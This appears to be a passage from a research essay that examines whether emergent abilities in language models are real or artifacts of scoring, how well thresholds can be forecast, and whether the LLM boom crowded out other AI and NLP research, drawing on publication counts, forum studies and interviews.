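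They next surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a list Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under either exact matching or multiple-choice scoring. These are probably also the most common ways to score a BIG-Bench task, which makes the figure weaker evidence. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a Google model whose scores had jumped on multiple-choice tasks. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

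Finally, the team produced jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. Networks that recognized handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several in a row right. These experiments establish that a metric can create a jump, but they leave open whether metrics created all the jumps in language models.

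The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. He said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The evidence did not support that much reassurance, so Schaeffer, a sceptic, was overclaiming.

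### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Snell and colleagues made this objection, and the Stanford team conceded that the best metric depends on what people want. In the ten-token example, a model that goes from 80% to 99% accuracy per token has become useful for the task, and counting wrong tokens makes that change look less important than it is.

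Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Forecasting a larger model's score is also harder than drawing a smooth curve afterwards. A forecaster has to choose the smooth measure beforehand, extend it to the larger model and then convert it back into the score that matters, and the conversion magnifies small errors. For a 100-token answer, 98% accuracy on each token gives 13% accuracy on the whole answer, while 99% gives 37%.

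Schaeffer later studied this difficulty with a different team, including Schoelkopf, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of models on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On one of them, ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%.

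Performance on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because a forecaster must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the correct answer doubles from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the model now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, even though it had smoothed the LaMDA curves in 2023.

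In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues report evidence of thresholds that do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss scored about equally well whatever their size. Scores on eight of the benchmarks rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

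On the two exams, the probability the models gave the correct option showed the same threshold, although it is a continuous measure. Their Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options 25%. The models may at first only have become less confident in wrong answers. This casts some doubt on the LaMDA test, where a smooth Brier curve served as evidence that the ability itself was growing smoothly.

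Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. Their result is good evidence against the idea that scoring explains everything. However, scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The threshold loss of 2.2 also applies only to their own training text, because losses on different text are not comparable. They did not know where the threshold was until models had crossed it.

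Lu and colleagues offered another explanation in 2024. As Krakauer and colleagues summarize it, larger models get predictably better at in-context learning (using the examples in a prompt), and training on instructions makes them better at following directions. Many apparently separate abilities would then be one ability applied to different tasks, which would help explain why scores on unrelated tasks rise at similar model sizes. This explanation is less reassuring about misuse, because a malicious user can supply examples and instructions as easily as a researcher can.

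### Forecasting from small models

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast some thresholds. They fine-tuned small models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that this moved the threshold towards weaker models. More examples moved it further. By varying the number of examples and fitting a formula to the results, they could estimate the point at which a model would succeed with only the few examples in a prompt. They tested this on four benchmarks whose thresholds were already known, and in some cases it worked using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

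The method does forecast abilities, but only over a fourfold increase in computation. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter version, well beyond that range. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it, so it can't predict a danger that nobody has imagined.

More general forecasts have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly. Only sudden improvement is emergence in the 2022 sense, so the study shows that forecasting is hard, but not that most abilities appear suddenly. Small changes in method also affected the results.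 On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily for one group's models but changed direction for another's, and one difference between the groups was how many answer choices they offered.

Poor tuning may explain some of the trouble. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that very small models are far more sensitive than larger ones to the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The team could not find a reliable scaling law when it tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 it found an accurate one, starting from models with just 4 million parameters. The law predicts loss, though, and the team acknowledges that it can be hard to know in advance which abilities come with a given loss.

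Developers face a further problem because they now do much more to a model after its initial training than they did in 2022. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this later training makes models that used similar amounts of computation differ widely in ability. Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than any one ability, so the fairly steady growth in METR's time horizons does not rule out sudden changes in particular abilities.

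### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, but researchers who plot ability against size usually train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

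Training only one model at each size can hide this. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size will see a failure followed by a success about half the time, and may conclude that the ability needs the larger size. The groups remained distinct when the team used a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. On this account, each model either learns the skill or doesn't, as Wei and colleagues' curves suggest, but the probability of learning it changes gradually with size.

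Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the final layers at random and retrained them 80 times. On MMLU, the scores of the version with half a billion parameters split into two groups, while those of the version with 1.5 billion did not. But the lower group scored close to 0%, when guessing would have earned 25%, because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore largely reflects whether the models had learned the format, and is weaker evidence of a difference in knowledge.

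*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models as they learn. It uses Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated string of digits, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved copies. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never made it.

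The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. This produced most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that learning which tokens to draw on was the bottleneck. The jump isn't a product of all-or-nothing scoring, because the researchers measured a probability. However, it occurred during training rather than as models grew, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

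A sudden change can be predictable, though the debate has often treated "sudden" and "unpredictable" as the same property. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. It gives a formula for estimating how many training updates a model needs before these heads form, based on the amount of text in each update and the length of the passages. A developer who had a reliable formula of this kind for a dangerous ability would have little reason to mind that the ability arrived suddenly.

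### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergent." They explain that in physics, a property is emergent when it allows a simpler description of a system that leaves out the details of its parts. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure without following each molecule. An emergent property doesn't have to appear abruptly. Abrupt improvement can also happen without emergence, as when a computer program works only once someone has written its last line.

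By this standard, test scores alone can't establish emergence. Researchers would have to show that a network had formed a simpler internal representation and was using it to do the task. One candidate is a small model trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board with no increase in scale. That evidence is disputed, since another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the case for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete. They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they think requires solving many problems with a few reusable ideas and consider unproven in language models.

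The criticism is fair, because Wei and colleagues had borrowed the term from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. But it does little to help a developer who needs to know whether the next model will have a dangerous ability, whatever the right name for it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still follows the 2022 usage, describing emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues contest the suddenness.

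## Whether language models crowded out other research

Some researchers objected less to the hype being false than to its effect on the rest of the field. They complained that language models had crowded out other work. That could mean the models dominated discussion, publications and careers, or money and computing power.

One topic can crowd out others only when they compete for something limited. A forum's front page holds only so many posts, and a department has only so many jobs, so more for one topic means less for the others. The number of papers has no such limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and 10% are on language models, which leaves 9,000 on other topics. If it later publishes 20,000 a year and 40% are on language models, 12,000 are on other topics. That is a third more papers than before, even though their share of the total has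 fallen from 90% to 60%.

### Discussion

Nobody appears to have counted how often users of r/MachineLearning complained about low-quality posts after ChatGPT came out, or how much of the front page was about language models. The moderators generally don't allow memes, rants or other low-effort posts, according to AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*. The rule that sends talk of AGI to r/singularity should also have kept out some of the hype.

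In June 2023 moderators across Reddit closed their forums to protest the company's decision to charge some outside apps for access to its data. Morris (2023) reported in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* that nearly 7,200 forums had gone dark by the morning of 12 June. Some protesters feared losing the tools that unpaid moderators use to remove spam and keep discussion on topic. Even if r/MachineLearning took part, a protest about fees is not evidence that language models had taken over the forum. The policy change did affect research on Reddit. Axios reported in *Thousands of Reddit communities go dark in protest of API changes* (2023) that researchers would not have to pay, but the notes to a dataset of the protest notices, *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024), describe large-scale collection as no longer feasible without outside funding.

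*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers 33,912 Reddit comments from 388 forums, posted between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. The team found them by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM". Because they collected only comments about AI, the data can't show whether AI displaced other subjects. The paper also names only the ten forums with the most comments, led by r/singularity with 6,797. r/MachineLearning is not among the ten, so it contributed at most 665 comments and possibly none.

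Qi and colleagues found both more positive and more negative emotion in technology forums than in others. The University of Rochester reported this as showing that the tech community was more divided over AI than the general public. The result isn't evidence about machine-learning researchers, because the "tech" group consisted of seven forums, such as r/ChatGPT and r/aiwars, which anyone can join without technical training. The comparison group included r/wallstreetbets, and the difference in positive emotion passed only the loosest of the team's three tests of statistical significance.

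The other study, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), does include r/MachineLearning. The researchers gathered posts from 39 forums between November 2022 and June 2025. They found 82,513 on r/MachineLearning and kept 5,689, or 7%, after searching for keywords about generative AI and discarding deleted posts. They kept 12% of posts from r/singularity and 30% from r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run language models on their own computers.

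The 7% is closer to a minimum than an estimate because the team also discarded posts with no text of their own, such as bare links. On r/technology, where people mostly share news stories, that left 13 of the 128,322 posts. The 7% therefore doesn't establish that language models never came to dominate r/MachineLearning. Across all the forums, posts expressed trust slightly more often than distrust, but nearly half the posts came from r/ChatGPT, where people mainly discuss using the product.

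For comparison, Castillo (2026), in *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, had Claude sort by subject the most upvoted research papers on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Of the top 100 from 2023 to 2026, 59% were about language models or AI. In 2019, during an earlier boom, 41% of the top 100 were about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two categories don't match exactly and Claude did the sorting. But a top 100 has a fixed number of places, so a larger share for AI left fewer for other subjects. Voters were still interested in other science. The paper with the most votes in Castillo's account, 2,408, claimed a room-temperature superconductor. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, got 1,351.

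### Publications

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, collected almost 250,000 papers dated from January 2022 to March 2025. Most came from four categories of arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before publication, and the rest from leading conferences and a journal. The team searched titles and abstracts for 90 keywords, then had a language model read the matching abstracts. By late 2024, language models featured in over 75% of the conference and journal papers and about 30% of the arXiv papers.

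The number of other papers is the total minus those that matched a keyword. In the table, ICLR is a general machine-learning conference, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL cover natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to work with human language.

| Where the papers appeared | All papers, 2022 | Others, 2022 | All papers, 2024 | Others, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, four AI categories | 52,642 | 46,916 | 85,645 | 57,945 |
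| ICLR | 1,094 | 951 | 2,260 | 1,586 |
| ACL | 1,032 | 738 | 1,916 | 433 |
| EMNLP | 1,372 | 852 | 2,273 | 429 |
| NAACL | 652 | 435 | 859 | 271 |

The arXiv figures closely resemble the invented example. The share of papers that matched a keyword rose from 11% to 32%, but the number of papers that didn't match also grew, by 24%. At the three NLP conferences, the number of non-matching papers fell by between 38% and 50%. On these counts, the complaint is right about the language conferences but not about AI research as a whole.

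The fall at those conferences is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The keywords include phrases such as "temporal reasoning", and about 10% of the matching papers from the conferences and journal did not mention language models. More importantly, a paper that uses a language model to translate Swahili counts as a language-model paper, even though it is still research on translation.

Counts by topic show less change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted papers from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics. Work on parsing sentences and distinguishing word senses was more common in the earlier period. But 39 topics, with 62% of the papers, were roughly balanced between the two periods, and no topic had disappeared.

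Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted key phrases, mostly from titles, for the main papers of five leading conferences. Papers with "language model" among their phrases rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025. The number of other papers nearly doubled, as the total grew from 8,733 to 19,800. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, also increased sharply, from about 128 to 2,101. Machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers 22 conferences, also describes translation research as levelling off.

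By this method, 19% of the 2025 papers were about language models, far below the 75% that Kostikova and colleagues found at their venues. The two figures cover different conferences and also measure different things. Key phrases from titles identify papers whose subject is language models, while a search of abstracts also finds papers that merely use them. People who quote a single percentage for "the share of research on language models" usually don't say which definition they are using.

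NLP researchers have also been changing where they publish. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established authors and found that the share of their output at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. Among new authors, the share publishing mostly at these conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. Jurgens attributes this more to changing habits about where to publish than to changing topics. Some of the work missing from ACL may therefore have moved elsewhere.

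### Software engineering

In the neighbouring field of software engineering, *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) classified all 4,790 research papers published at three leading conferences since 2018. The share of AI papers rose from 13.1% in 2018 to 54.7% in 2025, and most of the recent ones concerned language models.

They compared average yearly output in 2018–2022 with that in 2023–2025. The conferences published 222.5 more papers a year in the later period. AI papers accounted for 207.1 of that increase and other papers for 15.4, so non-AI output did not shrink overall. But at one conference, FSE, the yearly number of AI papers rose by 31.2 while that of other papers fell by 37.6. Non-AI papers also declined in 12 of 21 problem areas, most of all in software design.

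The team also analysed a survey in which 244 researchers answered open questions about their community. None of the questions mentioned AI, but 40% of respondents brought it up and 28% expressed a concern about it. One feared that "AI-slop" was "crowding out more meaningful research". AI-driven change was the main fear for the next generation for 20% of respondents, second only to publication pressure and wellbeing. But only 7% mentioned AI when asked for one change the community should make. The respondents volunteered, and a language model classified their answers, so the percentages are rough. Still, they show that the complaint extends well beyond a few vocal critics, and that most of the researchers had other priorities.

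### Careers

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, many of whom described an abrupt loss. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on former students' dissertation topics. Work that had taken a student five years seemed reproducible in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. At the EMNLP conference a week later, someone asked whether it would be the last NLP conference, but EMNLP has since grown by about two thirds.

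McCoy, who led the work on GPT-4 and rare ciphers, told Quanta that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research, which became either "no longer interesting" or "no longer practical" for academics. Research stops being interesting when a model has solved the problem, which is a success for the field but a setback for students writing dissertations on it. If the work has instead become impractical because only a large company can afford it, the problem may remain unsolved with fewer people working on it.

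Employers also pushed people towards language models. Nazneen Rajani, then at Hugging Face, recalled a manager saying that the company had fired some of its research team and that the rest would have to build large models or train them to follow instructions. Doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, one of those interviewed, said that students further into their dissertations "had to pivot hard", though nobody Dugan knew quit.

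In *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24*, Kyunghyun Cho (2024) tried to explain the mood among senior doctoral students at another large conference. In the 2010s, companies expected neural networks to transform their business and competed for the few people with doctorates in the field. They paid two to five times an academic salary and let recruits choose their own research. Students enrolled hoping for similar jobs, but by the time they were finishing, language models had become products. People with a bachelor's or master's degree can steadily improve a product by following standard procedures. Companies with a clear path to revenue also have less reason to pay researchers to choose their own projects. Most of the remaining research jobs required experience with large models.

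Cho was describing conversations, some with his own students, and did not count jobs. He also said that his team at Prescient Design, which develops antibodies, was still hiring specialists in computer vision and causal machine learning. But his account is persuasive because it explains how careers could narrow while the number of papers on other subjects kept growing. It also suggests that commercial success caused much of this narrowing, and that another profitable technology might have had the same effect.

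### Money and computing power

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known version of the third claim in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their best research and had started a rush into language models that left little room for other ideas. Chollet had designed ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He thought language models depended too much on memorized patterns, and wanted more work on combining neural networks with programs that search for a solution.

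Secrecy can slow research on any topic, so that half of the argument doesn't depend on language models being a dead end. The other half, that they drew money away from other approaches, assumes that they are one and requires a guess about how far the other approaches would have got. Much of the money might never have reached those approaches, because investors were paying for products that people already used. The theorems that models proved in 2026 also make it harder to call language models a detour, although their developers relied on more than scaling to prove them.

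Companies rarely disclose how they divide computing power between research directions, so most of the evidence is opinion. The main source is the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which over three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. According to TechSpot, the survey had 475 respondents and accompanied a 2025 report by a panel of researchers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report, thought the vast investments in scaling were misplaced.

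The panel also asked about hype, and 79% of respondents thought that perceptions of AI did not match reality, according to Mezha's *Researchers warn*. Gizmodo reported that the chapter on hype cited the consultancy Gartner's estimate that enthusiasm for generative AI had just passed its peak in November 2024.

These answers show that the doubters were not a fringe, but not that language models crowded out other research. A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think language models are the best use of the money. The Decoder noted that about two thirds of the respondents were academics. Academics know the field, but they also compete with companies whose budgets they can't match. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before the most impressive recent results.

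A better argument for spreading the money is that nobody knows where the next advance will come from. David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who co-wrote a Computing Community Consortium white paper, wants researchers to explore "along a broad front" because the current approach, though successful, is not the endpoint. If the field had put everything into its most successful method around 2010, it would have missed neural networks. Cho recalls that only a handful of laboratories took them seriously then and that many AI courses barely mentioned them.

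### The case for the shift

The people who moved to language models had good reasons to, even if they doubted the design. NLP researchers had spent decades building separate systems for translating, summarizing and answering questions, and then one kind of model did all of these well. Given the field's goals, it would have made little sense to keep improving the old systems. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still thinks the design behind these models is conceptually wrong for language, but he told Quanta that, with enough data, it "could do amazing things".

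Researchers can also adopt a new tool and keep studying the same questions. Saghi and colleagues found that 92.6% of software-engineering papers on AI since 2023 addressed problems the field was already studying. Not everyone who works on language models promotes them, either. By early 2025, over 30% of the language-model papers that Kostikova and colleagues examined discussed limitations such as faulty reasoning, hallucination and bias. Critics of the hype wrote some of those papers, but all of them count toward the share of research on language models that other critics complain about.

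The concentration of effort in AI, whatever its effect on parsing research, now also benefits other sciences. The physicist Andrew Strominger and three colleagues chose a problem that experts had failed to solve despite a concerted effort, but that was clear enough to give to a model. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model eventually solved the whole problem. Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, worked at OpenAI, but even he had expected the model to fail.

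This argument is strong and probably explains most of the movement out of the older NLP topics, but it explains less well why so many people moved at once. Researchers follow rewards as well as results, and rewards don't always go to the best results. Jurgens estimates that an NLP paper at a general machine-learning conference gets 75% to 118% more citations than it would have got at an ACL conference. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta that her group turned to BERT, a Google language model from 2018, because it was "what's trending". As a young researcher, she reasoned, "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?"

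### Productive shift or harmful narrowing

If the shift to language models was productive, the problems researchers left behind should mostly be solved. Researchers could check this by running current models on the old tests, including in languages with little written text. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta that the field had neglected all but about five languages. A task that models handle well in English but badly in Yoruba is still unsolved, so a fall in research on it would be a loss.

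Papers that use language models should beat the best earlier methods in a fair comparison. One respondent in the software-engineering survey complained that many such papers never compare their results with a solution that doesn't use one. If that is common, researchers may be replacing cheaper methods that work just as well.

A narrower range of research topics can harm a field even when each project succeeds. Saghi and colleagues cite a study of the natural sciences by Hao and colleagues, which found that the use of AI tools was associated with more productive and influential scientists but a smaller range of topics overall. Scientists in a field have difficulty noticing this narrowing because each of them has made a sensible choice.

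Saghi and colleagues warn that counts of accepted papers can't establish crowding out. The most direct test would use rejected papers. Researchers who submit fewer papers on other subjects may have found something better to work on. But if they submit as many as before and reviewers reject more of them at the same quality, papers on language models are taking their places. ICLR already publishes its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers, so someone could begin this comparison now.
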